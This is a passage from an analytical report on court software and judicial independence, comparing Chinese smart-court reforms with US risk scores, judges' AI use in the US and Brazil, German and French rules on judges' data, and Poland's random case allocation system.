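| Firms whose opponent came from the same province | Down 5.3 percentage points |
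| Firms whose opponent came from another province | Down 1.8 percentage points |

Yang and colleagues point out that court fees are an imperfect measure, because judges sometimes split them even when the defendant is clearly liable. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only complete wins and losses, and when they looked at how much money courts awarded. Local firms did no worse against other local firms, so courts had not simply become harsher on defendants. Missing judgments are less of a problem here than in other research, because the gaps did not follow the timing of the reform.

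The most convincing comparison is among lawsuits filed in the six months before the reform. The same judges ruled for local firms less often in cases they decided just after the reform than in cases they decided just before it. This difference was larger than the overall effect because the reform also encouraged small outside firms to bring weaker claims against large local ones.

Other signs suggest that judges were not just replacing one bias with another. Outside plaintiffs appealed 15.4% less often, and judges became 24.7% more likely to let them have evidence examined or call an expert. Judges also wrote longer reasons and relied 11.2% less on open-ended principles such as "fairness", which can be used to get around a more specific rule. They did so after local officials had lost some of their hold over them, although they were still free to use those principles. Court software, by contrast,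 starts from the idea that judges' discretion leads to unequal judgments.

After the reform, judges who ruled for local firms more often no longer got more promotions. Judges with less experience of high-stakes cases became slightly more likely to be promoted (a 1.4% rise), perhaps because provincial officials know local judges less well.

Investment from outside a county rose by 11.2% after the reform, and Liu and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the gains could reach 1.9% of GDP. Lei and Li, who studied lawsuits involving listed companies from 2012 to 2018, also found that the reform reduced judicial bias.

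According to Ding Lianghua (2023) in *司法“去地方化”改革反思*, provinces gained only "limited" control over local courts, because the constitution has local legislatures create the courts at their own level and because some regions are much richer than others. Ding argues that local courts become biased when local authorities treat them as another government department, not just because they are local. If so, a court that the province treats as a department would have the same problem.

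### Does any of this apply to software?

Liu and colleagues tested a change in who pays and promotes judges, so their results are not direct evidence about AI. They list AI help with sentencing among several other reforms of the period. Most of these reforms took effect nationwide at once, so they cannot explain why courts that changed early differed from courts that changed late. Sentencing software is also not used in lawsuits between companies.

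The closest study of digital courts, Miao, Li and He's *数字司法改革与企业投资* (2025), examines pilots of the "mobile micro-court", which lets people conduct a lawsuit by phone. It finds that firms in pilot areas invested more, with a stronger effect for firms that the state does not own and in areas with less developed finance. Miao and colleagues attribute the increase to easier access to courts, more openness and better judgments. An outside firm that can file from home has less reason to fear a trip to a hostile county, but the micro-court does not control how judges decide cases.

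Software could still extend the reform to lawsuits between provinces, where it had the least effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that control went to the provinces and not to Beijing partly because it is much easier to supervise 31 provincial governments than more than 2,800 counties. The national platform removes much of the difficulty of supervising so many counties, because it lets the SPC see every court's cases in real time.

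The SPC has already intervened in such lawsuits without AI by setting up circuit courts, which are its branches in the provinces. Cai and colleagues found that these courts cut the advantage of politically connected firms by two thirds. *Judicial Institution, Local Protection and Market Segmentation* reports that they also made it easier for small and private firms to ask the SPC for a retrial. Unlike a deviation warning, a circuit court hears the losing firm's arguments.

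### Like cases alike

The argument from equality applies to all kinds of cases. If two people commit the same theft, their sentences should not depend on which judge they get. Judges are also less consistent than they may think. *Man and machine* lists experiments in which judges or jurors were swayed by an arbitrary first number (anchoring), by knowing how events turned out, and by whether a person belonged to their own group. A program that ignored these influences would treat people more equally, and those with the least money for lawyers might gain the most.

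Consistency checks can preserve local bias because the Supreme People's Court's standard of consistency includes a court's own earlier judgments, as *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du 2019) explains. If a county court had favoured local firms for ten years, a warning system built on its judgments would flag the first judge who treated an outsider fairly. Judgments from the court above might correct this, but only if that court had been fairer.

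Evidence from Shanghai's 206 System shows how hard it is to distinguish fairness from repetition. In the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin analyze data from the city's prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing proposals that prosecutors prepared with AI, compared with 65.6% of the others. Cases with AI help also took 23% less time. Wu and Lin think the system makes sentences more consistent and seems to reduce arbitrary detention.

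The proposals may have been better, but judges would also have accepted more of them if prosecutors used the software mainly in simple cases or if the court's own software suggested similar sentences. Wu and Lin report that prosecutors who had seen the sentence the program predicted found it very hard to depart from it, even when the case called for a different one. This is another example of anchoring. Some prosecutors also show the prediction to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea, while defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that anyone is using it.

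Chinese legal scholars have raised a related objection. Ma Changshan argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that AI can promote formal justice, meaning the even application of rules, but can hardly deliver a just result in a complex case. Li Ting (2023) also accepts in *人工智能时代的司法公正* that software helps courts judge like cases alike, but doubts that it can meet people's demand for justice in their own case. This objection is weaker for an ordinary car loan case than for a theft by someone who was hungry.

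### One mistake for everyone

A common sentencing norm makes courts share the same error. Suppose 100 courts each sentence 100 thieves a year, and every judge follows the local norm. If half the norms are two months too high and half are two months too low, 5,000 people serve a total of about 830 extra years. If a single national norm replaces them and is two months too high, all 10,000 people serve extra time, totaling about 1,670 years. If it is two months too low, nobody serves extra time. With an even chance of either, the expected excess is about 830 years, the same as under the local norms.

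Centralisation therefore doesn't produce more excess punishment on average, as long as the centre is equally likely to err in either direction. It also makes errors easier to fix once they are known, but harder to notice, because under a national norm a lawyer can't point out, for example, that thieves in the next county get four months less.

The central authorities may also be biased in one direction for years at a time. During an anti-crime campaign, they want heavier sentences, and a national norm could impose them everywhere at once. Local courts with their own norms would probably follow the campaign too, but less evenly.

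### Putting interventions on the record

The other argument for central control is that platforms such as Jiangxi's and Yibin's expose improper influence by recording what court leaders do. This also gives honest judges and leaders some protection, because they can tell a powerful friend that someone higher up will see the record.

How well this works depends on who checks the record. The 2014 reform had less effect where the local leader had previously worked for the provincial government. Liu et al. infer that such leaders could still lobby their former colleagues, who now controlled the courts. A complete record would not help much if those colleagues also checked it. Firms with provincial or central contracts kept their advantage for a similar reason, because control of the courts had not moved above their patrons.

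Logging an intervention also does not make it proper. If the party centre wants a certain result, court leaders can record every step they take to reach it and comply with the rules throughout. Papagianneas and Junius explain that official thinking leaves no room to object to this, because the party claims sole authority to decide what is good for society. On this view, a fair outcome is one that serves the party's goals, and nobody else can legitimately propose a different standard. Judges may tell the SPC that a norm is wrong, and litigants can appeal, but no court, legislature or newspaper independent of the party can make the SPC change a norm.

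### Company lawsuits and cases against the state

The benefits and risks of central control depend largely on whether the centre cares who wins. In a dispute over an unpaid delivery between firms from two counties, it usually does not. It wants firms to trade across counties and contracts to be enforced, as does the firm from outside the court's county. Papagianneas finds that political pressure on judges is less pronounced in civil and commercial cases than in administrative and criminal ones. Central control therefore offers the most benefit and the least risk in commercial cases.

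Favouritism can move to a part of the decision that is harder to check. In the trademark cases that Yang and colleagues studied, non-local plaintiffs were more likely to win than local ones but received less money. In 97% of the cases, courts set compensation within a legal range without proof of the actual loss, which leaves judges a lot of discretion. The plaintiffs may also have differed in ways the study did not capture. For example, a brand owner suing small shops far from home would tend to win often and collect little each time.

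Suits against local government show that citizens can gain too. Cao, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Suing the government under weak rule of law*, studied a reform that sent such suits to a court in another county of the same prefecture (the level between county and province). The reform made government bodies 3.9 percentage points more likely to lose. Outcomes did not change for the county whose own court heard the other counties' cases, which suggests that the effect came from moving cases away from the defendant's county. The effect was larger in suits against powerful departments such as the police, and for individuals than for firms, but smaller in suits against the county government as a whole. Trials took longer, and people became less satisfied with their local governments, perhaps because more lawsuits exposed more abuses.

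This reform moved the case to another county, beyond the defendant's influence, without giving anyone new power to direct the judge, who decided it with the usual discretion. Supervision software can instead make it easier for court leaders to direct judges, as in Yibin, where it alerted them to certain suits against government departments. The evidence better supports a platform that automatically moves such suits to another county than one that alerts the court president.

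Cao and colleagues note that the reform was feasible partly because it restrained lower officials without threatening the political system. The centre has no similar reason to restrain itself. In a prosecution for subversion, or a suit over a project that Beijing supports, the central government has an interest in the result, so moving control upwards gives an interested party more power over the judge. Local pressure might have given a defendant some protection if the county's leaders had wanted to avoid trouble. Researchers cannot easily test this, because courts do not have to publish judgments that involve national security.

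## How do courts in democracies use AI, and who controls it?

American courts gave judges statistical predictions about defendants long before China had smart courts, and judges in many democracies now also use language models. How much this software limits a judge's discretion depends on who commissions it, who finds out when the judge departs from its advice, what happens then, and whether the parties can challenge the advice.

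### How American courts score a defendant's risk

A risk assessment tool estimates the chance that a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date. American judges see the results when they decide on bail and, in some states, when they pass sentence. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. A private foundation developed it and published the scoring rules, so anyone can calculate a score. For the risk of missing court, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction, two for a missed hearing in the past two years (four for more than one) and one for an older missed hearing. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing has four points, which converts to a 4 on the tool's six-point scale.

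Local officials decide what to recommend for a defendant with a risk score of 4. One county may recommend release with text-message reminders, and another weekly visits to a supervising officer. The research review *Man and machine* notes that statistics can't determine where to set the threshold for detention. Lowering it means detaining more people who would have caused no trouble, while raising it means releasing more people who will.

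COMPAS, Equivant's rival tool, is much less open. It draws on the defendant's file and an interview, and shows the results as bars on a scale from one to ten. Equivant publishes little about the calculation, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a simple weighted sum. Most of these tools use older statistical methods instead of modern machine learning. *Man and machine* identifies only one exception in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

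### State v. Loomis

In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS chart that showed a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

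Loomis argued on appeal that he could not test a secret formula, that the score described a group of people instead of him, and that it improperly used his sex as a factor. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

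The Wisconsin court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must warn judges that the formula is a trade secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders.

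These warnings call for caution but don't give judges a way to check a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the lawyers on both sides could say little about how COMPAS works. The main limit is also hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen three high risk scores may choose a longer sentence without mentioning them. But Loomis at least knew about the score, because his lawyer could read the report, while defence lawyers in Shanghai often don't know that prosecutors have used a prediction.

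The secrecy has continued since Loomis's case. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that private companies supply most of the tools state governments use. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York, the expert witness Cynthia Rudin could examine COMPAS only under its owners' strict confidentiality terms. Few defendants could pay for such an expert, and the work would have to start again in the next case because she may not publish what she learned. The paper cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who argues that companies should not be able to use trade secrets to withhold evidence in criminal trials, and that judges can protect the secrets by restricting who sees them.

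### How accurate are the scores?

Researchers often test a risk-assessment tool by measuring how often it gives a person who reoffended a higher score than a person who did not. Guessing would be right half the time. *Man and machine* summarises studies that put the figure between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. For sentencing tools, the larger studies range from 57% to 75%. The scores are therefore more accurate than guessing, but even the best tools put at least a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. The studies usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so their results partly depend on where the police look for crime.

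In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and the dispute that followed showed that designers also choose which measure of accuracy to equalise between groups. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend. In both groups, a tool identifies 70% of future reoffenders, and 70% of the people it labels high risk do reoffend. Yet for every 100 people in each group, it wrongly labels 15 of the 50 who will not reoffend in the first group (30%) and 6 of the 80 in the second (7.5%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise every such measure at once. The person who picks the measure, often a company's statistician, therefore decides which group bears more of the mistakes.

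The tools still have to be compared with judges, who also make mistakes. *Man and machine* discusses a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a model on bail decisions. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous. In simulations, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. However, no court used that model, and a separate comparison found that the PSA was needlessly harsher than judges deciding alone.

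### How often do judges depart from the advice?

In the one randomised field trial, judges departed from the PSA's advice in three cases out of ten, a high rate for a tool that is supposed to sway them. Even the 70% rate of agreement probably overstates its influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. If the PSA recommended the lenient option in 80% of cases, and judges independently chose it in 80% of cases, the two would still agree 68% of the time.

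Other evidence also suggests a small effect. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the computer's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with the tools, which would reduce a detention rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the field trial, a much stronger test, found no significant difference in judges' errors. In Virginia, the effect of the recommendations on sentences shrank over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on them.

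Judges don't always do better by departing from an algorithm's advice. Stevenson and Doleac's study of the Virginia tool found that judges departed from its advice by giving black defendants longer sentences. A study of 62 bail judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances that it left out. Others did worse, partly because they detained people for having an address in another state, which predicted little.

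American judges may depart from recommendations so freely because they face few consequences for it. New Jersey's bail law requires a judge who releases a defendant on terms other than those recommended to explain why in the release order. Yibin's platform also makes officials account for their choices, but a New Jersey judge's explanation goes to the parties, who can use it on appeal, rather than to a division chief who controls the judge's promotion. American judges do face political pressure, since most states hold some form of judicial election. A judge who releases a defendant with a high score risks a political backlash if that person kills someone, while detaining a defendant with a low score carries almost no political risk. The pressure therefore runs in one direction, as it does with Shanghai's alerts about suspended sentences.

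### American judges choosing their own AI

Nobody has imposed language models on US federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen judges, 112 of whom responded. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. With so few responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

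Courts in democracies mostly use AI to find the law. Among judges surveyed, 30% had used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. LawNext notes how few had gone further. Two judges (1.8%) had used it to draft orders or opinions, another 1.8% to "make decisions" and 4.5% to "inform decisions". Judges in Shenzhen, by contrast, have a system whose main function is to draft the reasons for their judgments.

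Each judge sets the rules for their own staff. Of the 108 who described theirs, 22 formally prohibit AI, 19 discourage it, 36 permit it and 26 have no official policy. These categories are loose. One judge who permits AI does not let staff use it for reasoning or writing, and another who prohibits it still lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, a commercial legal database. A third judge's clerk asked a chatbot to redo a memo she had just finished, and ten of the eleven cases the chatbot cited were fake.

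US federal court administrators issued guidance on AI in July 2025 but did not publish it. Ho and Martin (2026) report in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that it covers buying, using and securing AI tools and warns judges against delegating their core functions. According to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, New Jersey's court system has explored generative AI since 2023 and worked on guidance with the state's bar association, while other courts lack the money for approved tools or technical staff.

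In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge who also co-wrote the survey, describes using AI in a Texas voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcripts. He needed a way to search the record, so he approached Merlin, a company that sells document-review software, and the court's technicians checked the software's security. After publishing his decision, he asked the system to draft one as an experiment. Only two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant. It applied the legal standard the plaintiffs had proposed, and Rodriguez suspects this was because they had filed more briefs than the defendants.

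The model was older, and current models would probably do better. The episode still shows that a party can influence a summary without knowing that the judge will use one. Nobody above Rodriguez chose the software or saw what he did with it, so his internal independence was not at risk. But the parties had to rely on his care, and most judges would have no reason to publish an account like his.

This freedom also gives commercial publishers considerable influence. Judges use the AI in legal databases more often than general chatbots, and 38% had used Westlaw's. Ho and Martin report that when researchers asked for every crime in the US Code, Westlaw's tool found less than half as many provisions as a Google model did, and it invented 121. Judges who trust the established brand may therefore get a worse answer. Westlaw's designers also decide what counts as "all the relevant provisions" for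 both judges and thousands of lawyers.

### Judges' data in Germany and France

Before AI was an issue, German judges went to court over who could see their work. The state of Hesse had put its data-processing agency, which belongs to the executive, in charge of the network on which judges stored their files. Several judges objected that administrators could open their drafts, and wanted the judiciary to run the network.

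The judges won only in part. In 2010 a disciplinary and service court for Hessian judges, part of the appeal court in Frankfurt, ruled that the agency could not run the network until the justice ministry issued binding rules on how administrators handle documents from judges' deliberations and let the judges' elected representatives join it, on equal terms, in checking compliance. The Federal Court of Justice upheld this in 2011, and in 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the judges' complaint.

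In Germany, the executive may therefore run judges' computers, but only under conditions it does not set itself. Chinese platforms, by contrast, collect judges' working steps so that leaders can see them. The German conditions also address Fan's point about the panopticon, because they reduce the fear of being watched without requiring a judge to prove that anybody looked.

French lawmakers were worried about people outside the courts profiling judges. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures suggesting that some administrative judges rejected nearly all appeals against deportation orders while others rejected far fewer. A law of March 2019 then made it an offence to reuse the names of judges or court clerks from published decisions in order to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. France's Constitutional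 Council accepted the ban, reasoning that such profiles could let litigants pick favourable courts or put pressure on judges.

Some English-language reports wrongly described this as a ban on legal prediction. A company may still use published decisions to estimate how much compensation French courts award for a broken leg, as long as it does not profile the judge. The justice ministry authorised a project of that kind, DataJust, in 2020 and abandoned it in 2022.

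France's ban on profiling judges protects their external independence but limits what the public can learn about how they differ. Wu's study of Beijing judgments, which found that a few judges depart markedly from the norm, would be legally risky in France. *Man and machine* cites research that found extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases, and people facing deportation have a strong interest in knowing about them. The ban is also aimed at the reuse of public data, so it probably would not stop a court president from profiling judges with the court's own records, as Chinese court leaders are expected to do.

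### Brazil's court-run programme

Brazil's courts, like China's, have a heavy caseload. Edson Fachin, who presides over the Supreme Court and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), put it at 75 million cases in June 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) calculate in *JudgeGPT* that the average Brazilian judge issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 56 minutes for each ruling, without allowing any time for hearings or procedural orders.

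Brazil's CNJ sets national policy for the courts and regulates their technology, but does not decide lawsuits. Judges hold nine of its fifteen seats, and citizens chosen by Congress, prosecutors and lawyers hold the rest. If something goes wrong, a litigant can appeal to judges who did not write the rules. In China, the court that sets the rules for the software is also the highest court of appeal. The separation in Brazil is incomplete, because the same person leads the CNJ and the Supreme Court.

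In 2020 the CNJ issued one of the first sets of rules on AI in courts. It replaced them in 2025 with Resolution 615, after a three-day public hearing where judges, civil society and experts made suggestions (CNJ, 2025). The new rules sort systems by risk, much like the EU's AI Act. Judges may use AI to summarise and draft but not to ask what they should decide, and a person must review the text before it enters a judgment. Courts may not use software to predict reoffending from someone's personality or behaviour profile. Outputs must also be explainable and open to challenge. Ferrari, a federal judge, helped draft the resolution, which may explain some of the article's enthusiasm for it.

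Brazil's courts build most of their AI systems themselves. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counts 157 projects in 43 courts. The courts owned 133 of these projects, 92 were in regular use, and 128 had begun in 2024 or 2025. Asked for up to three aims per project, the courts named speed for 105 projects and more uniform case law for only 16. Chinese officials, by contrast, name consistency as one of the main purposes of their systems.

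Central control is looser in practice than in the rules. The CNJ has a national store of data from more than 337 million proceedings, but only 29 of the 157 projects use it. Courts classed 108 projects as low risk and six as high risk, and had not assessed 40. Thirteen projects had public reports on how well they worked, and two had impact assessments. Low-risk projects get lighter oversight, and 56 projects generate text such as draft rulings, so some of the low-risk labels are worth rechecking.

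Courts also use commercial AI. In a separate survey of 51 courts, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 24 reported using Google's Gemini and 21 OpenAI's GPT models. Twelve said they relied on personal accounts, half of them free, and the courts ranked dependence on outside suppliers among their more serious concerns. Individual judges have also adopted AI. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who agreed to move to a busy civil court only because he was willing to try AI. He built it into his team's routine after watching videos and talking to colleagues, and says the team checks everything.

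The weakest point is disclosure to the parties. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, explains that under a 2026 amendment judges may choose whether to disclose that AI helped write a ruling, although the court's system must record it automatically. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI. A right to challenge AI output is of little use to a party who does not know AI was used. The logs could also be used to monitor judges, as in China, but they are meant to record that a judge used AI, not that the judge disagreed with it.

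In their column *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), Barboza and Buss (2026) argue that decisive stages of judging still fall outside the CNJ's rules. Requiring a person to review the draft does not help much if the software has already left out the precedent that would have changed it.

### Where does the contrast with China hold?

| System | Who commissions it | Who sees a departure from its advice | What follows a departure | Can a party challenge the advice? |
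| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US risk scores | States and counties, often from private firms | The judge and usually both sides | Sometimes a written explanation | Yes, but the formula may be secret |
| US federal judges' AI tools | Individual judges, or publishers whose databases they use | Normally nobody outside the judge's office | Nothing | Only by appealing against the ruling |
| Brazil's court systems | Mostly individual courts, under CNJ rules | Normally only the judge and staff | No penalty under the CNJ's rules | Yes under the rules, but judges need not disclose AI use |
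| Chinese warning systems | Local courts and, increasingly, the SPC | The judge and, in many systems, court leaders | An explanation, a referral or, in some places, a blocked case | Only indirectly, because the parties do not see the warnings |

The clearest difference, shown in the third and fourth columns, is that none of the democratic systems here sends a judge's disagreement with the AI to a superior who can refer the case elsewhere and who influences the judge's career. This could explain why American judges ignore three recommendations in ten, although no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

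The last column shows a smaller difference. Loomis could read his score but not the formula, and a Brazilian litigant may not know that a model summarised the evidence. In both countries a court can in principle order disclosure even if whoever runs the system objects, as the New York court did with COMPAS. A Chinese litigant has to request disclosure from a court overseen by the same authorities that oversee the software.

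AI vendors have influence over courts in democracies as well as in China. Ho and Martin warn that if judges treat a language model as a neutral guide to what a word in a statute means, they hand some of their power of interpretation to the company that chose the model's training data. Unless a contract prevents it, an AI company with a case before a judge might also learn something from the judge's earlier questions to its chatbot. Alibaba's position at the Hangzhou Internet Court raises a similar conflict of interest. An American judge who uses a personal account may have less protection from vendors than a Shenzhen judge whose system is cut off from the internet.

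Automation bias is harder to compare. *Man and machine* finds little sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, but a score is easier to ignore than a finished draft. Ho and Martin recount that two federal judges admitted their staff had used AI on orders that turned out to contain invented material. One order attributed fabricated quotations to the defendants and said the court had denied motions it had granted. Each judge signed an order without catching the mistakes, although neither had a superior pressing them to accept the software's answer.

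Unlike a judge in Yibin, the Hessian judges could sue over how the executive ran their computers and obtain binding conditions. That remedy depends on courts that the government does not control, and it is less secure where a justice ministry runs the software, as Poland's does with the program that assigns cases to judges.

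## Have governments outside China used such software to steer decisions?

Poland's justice ministry runs the program that picks the judge for most civil and criminal cases. Both the last government and the present one have been accused of rigging it, but nobody has proved the accusations. The evidence is stronger in the United States, where records and a lawsuit indicate that the immigration agency altered a program that advised its officers on whom to detain, until the program could no longer recommend release.

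### How Poland picks a judge

Since 2018 Poland's ordinary courts have used the Random Case Allocation System (SLPS in Polish). Wachowiec and Kalisz (2025), in *Digitalising Justice*, report that a private company built it under a government tender and that the justice ministry owns the source code. A judge told them that court presidents and heads of division used to assign cases at their discretion, although Myrcha (2026), a deputy justice minister answering a member of parliament, writes that the rules required courts to assign cases in order of arrival under a fixed division of duties.

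SLPS assigns cases partly by workload and partly at random. Informatyk Zakładowy's *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej* (2021) describes version 1.11. The program lists the judges in a division who hear that category of case and calculates a "cost" of giving the case to each of them. The judges with the lowest cost form a pool of a preset size, and a hardware random number generator picks one of them as reporting judge, the panel member who prepares the case. The program then adds the cost of the new case to that judge's load, which makes the judge less likely to be in the next pool.

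This is meant to divide work fairly, and judges whom Wachowiec and Kalisz interviewed generally preferred it to the old method. It works less well in small courts. One judge, whose division receives about 100 cases a year, had heard at a training session that the program only starts to even out workloads at around 500. In 2021 a fault in one court classified some judges as new, and the program gave them the wrong cases.

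### Influence without touching a judgment

Software that assigns judges to cases can affect the result as much as a court president who assigns them by hand. Judges differed only modestly in the ordinary criminal sentences that Wu studied in Beijing, but they may well differ more in cases about a politician or a disputed reform.

Suppose a division has twelve judges, two of whom would rule for the government in 80% of a certain kind of case, while the other ten would do so in 30%. If all twelve are in the draw, one of the two gets the case one time in six, and the government wins about 38% of the time. Now suppose the pool holds only four judges, and the two are always in it because somebody has kept their caseloads light. One of them gets the case half the time, and the government wins 55% of the time. In both situations, the random number generator works correctly and every judge decides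 freely.

The parties would find this hard to notice. They can look up a report of the draw online, but it doesn't show why other judges were missing from the pool. A deviation warning at least pressures a judge who knows about it and might resist.

Parties may also suspect manipulation where there is none. A lawyer told Wachowiec and Kalisz that he becomes suspicious if the same judge gets five to eight of one person's 30 similar cases. In a simple lottery among ten judges, at least one would get five or more of the 30 cases over 90% of the time, and eight or more less than 10% of the time. SLPS favours judges with less work, so such clusters should be rarer, but nobody outside the ministry has the data to check this.

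### The dispute over the algorithm

The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the algorithm and went to court when the ministry did not provide it. A Warsaw administrative court dismissed the claim in September 2018, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022). Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports why a court refused a request for the code and the algorithm. The court regarded source code as a technical tool that contains no message about public matters, and feared that outsiders could use the algorithm to interfere with draws. The second reason is weak if the draw is truly random, because knowing the algorithm would not help anyone predict the result.

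In July 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled for the foundation. Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland* reports that the minister had to give access to the details of the algorithm. *The Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*, from the University of Warsaw research centre DELab UW, gives a narrower account, stressing that the court did not decide whether the source code counts as public information.

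The Polish Ministry of Justice now publishes its own description of the draw, the 44-page *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (2025), which covers version 1.18, the version that went live in June 2025. The document partly answers a complaint from people Wachowiec and Kalisz interviewed, who said the algorithm was secret. But it does not prove that the ministry's computers follow the published description. An IT expert who worked on the system told Wachowiec and Kalisz that a single draw is "completely unverifiable, unauditable", because nobody can repeat the sequence to confirm that it was fair.

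Jan Żankowski, an engineer whom the foundation consulted, explained in a comment published by Moje Państwo that even publishing the source code would not be enough, because somebody could subtly change the version that runs or repeat the draw until they got the judge they wanted. He proposed publishing the inputs as well, such as the list of judges and their allocation coefficients, and taking the random numbers from a public source such as the day's lottery results or share prices. Anyone could then rerun the draw and should get the same judge.

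### After the change of government

Donald Tusk's coalition won power from the Law and Justice party in late 2023, but the ministry still owns the system. In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that judges had called it the "ziobrolotek", a pun on "lottery" and the name of Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced the system. He also said that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) records that he attributed this to IT specialists, but he offered no proof. If it was possible, his own side could also have done it for almost two years.

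Opponents of the new government accuse it of steering cases by other means. Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), an opinion piece by a party to one such case, alleges that court managers moved judges appointed after 2017 out of important divisions in Warsaw. It says that judges sent by the minister replaced them and were more likely to be drawn for cases because they had light caseloads. SLPS could produce that effect, as the example of the twelve judges shows, but the writer has an obvious interest in the accusation. The government also had another reason to move the judges appointed after 2017, since it disputes the way they were appointed.

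Żurek's ministry has loosened the lottery. Under a rule in force since 1 November 2025, the head of a division may have the program draw only the reporting judge for a three-judge panel. The division head then names the other two under rules that the court's president sets after consulting the court's college, which helps manage the court. Myrcha defends the change as more efficient. The program used to draw all three judges, so some judges sat on a dozen or more panels, and it was hard to find dates when all the members were free.

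Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) objects that the ministry selects the people who will now choose most of the panel. The headline overstates the change, because the reporting judge is still drawn at random, but the objection is serious, since two judges can outvote the third. It has less force where a court uses rules like the Polish Ministry of Justice's example, which takes judges from an alphabetical list and cases in order of arrival. Anybody could check whether a division head had followed such a list, whereas parties could not check the old draw. A year after the change, the ministry says that it has sped up three-judge cases in large courts and that there are practically no complaints. The number of complaints is poor evidence of fairness, since a party who loses to a chosen panel may not know how the court chose it.

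The ministry also commissioned a security audit. Mazur (2025), another deputy minister, told parliament that it would cover the source code, configuration and internal network, and would end on 10 January 2026. NIK, Poland's Supreme Audit Office, had earlier examined SLPS in less depth, as one of several court IT projects, looking at how the ministry had prepared them and spent the money. It is unclear what the security audit found. Even if it found no problems, that would not refute the accusation about light caseloads, because that kind of steering requires no security breach.

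Poland's ministry is also extending its software to the content of judgments. Myrcha lists a "digital judge's assistant" for disputes over Swiss franc loans, with a database of EU rulings, a calculator and an algorithm that drafts decisions. Thousands of borrowers and several banks have a lot of money at stake in these cases. If the ministry selected the rulings in the database, it would have the kind of influence that China's Supreme People's Court (SPC) has through its Case Database. Nothing suggests that the ministry has used the assistant this way.

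### What the EU's court decided

EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* summarises a question about case allocation that a Warsaw court referred to the EU's Court of Justice. According to the referring court, the Warsaw court's college had released a judge from cases she already had without meeting the legal conditions. SLPS then drew a replacement. The referring court asked whether a tribunal formed this way was independent, given that a minister had developed the program and neither judges nor parties could inspect its code.

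EU Law Radar argues that the draw can make an irregular removal look legitimate, because the result appears random even though someone has already intervened. In March 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the court, also found that the main fault lay in the human decision. He proposed that EU law should forbid a college to withdraw cases without set criteria and stated reasons, even if the judge agrees. He accepted random allocation by computer as long as safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference.

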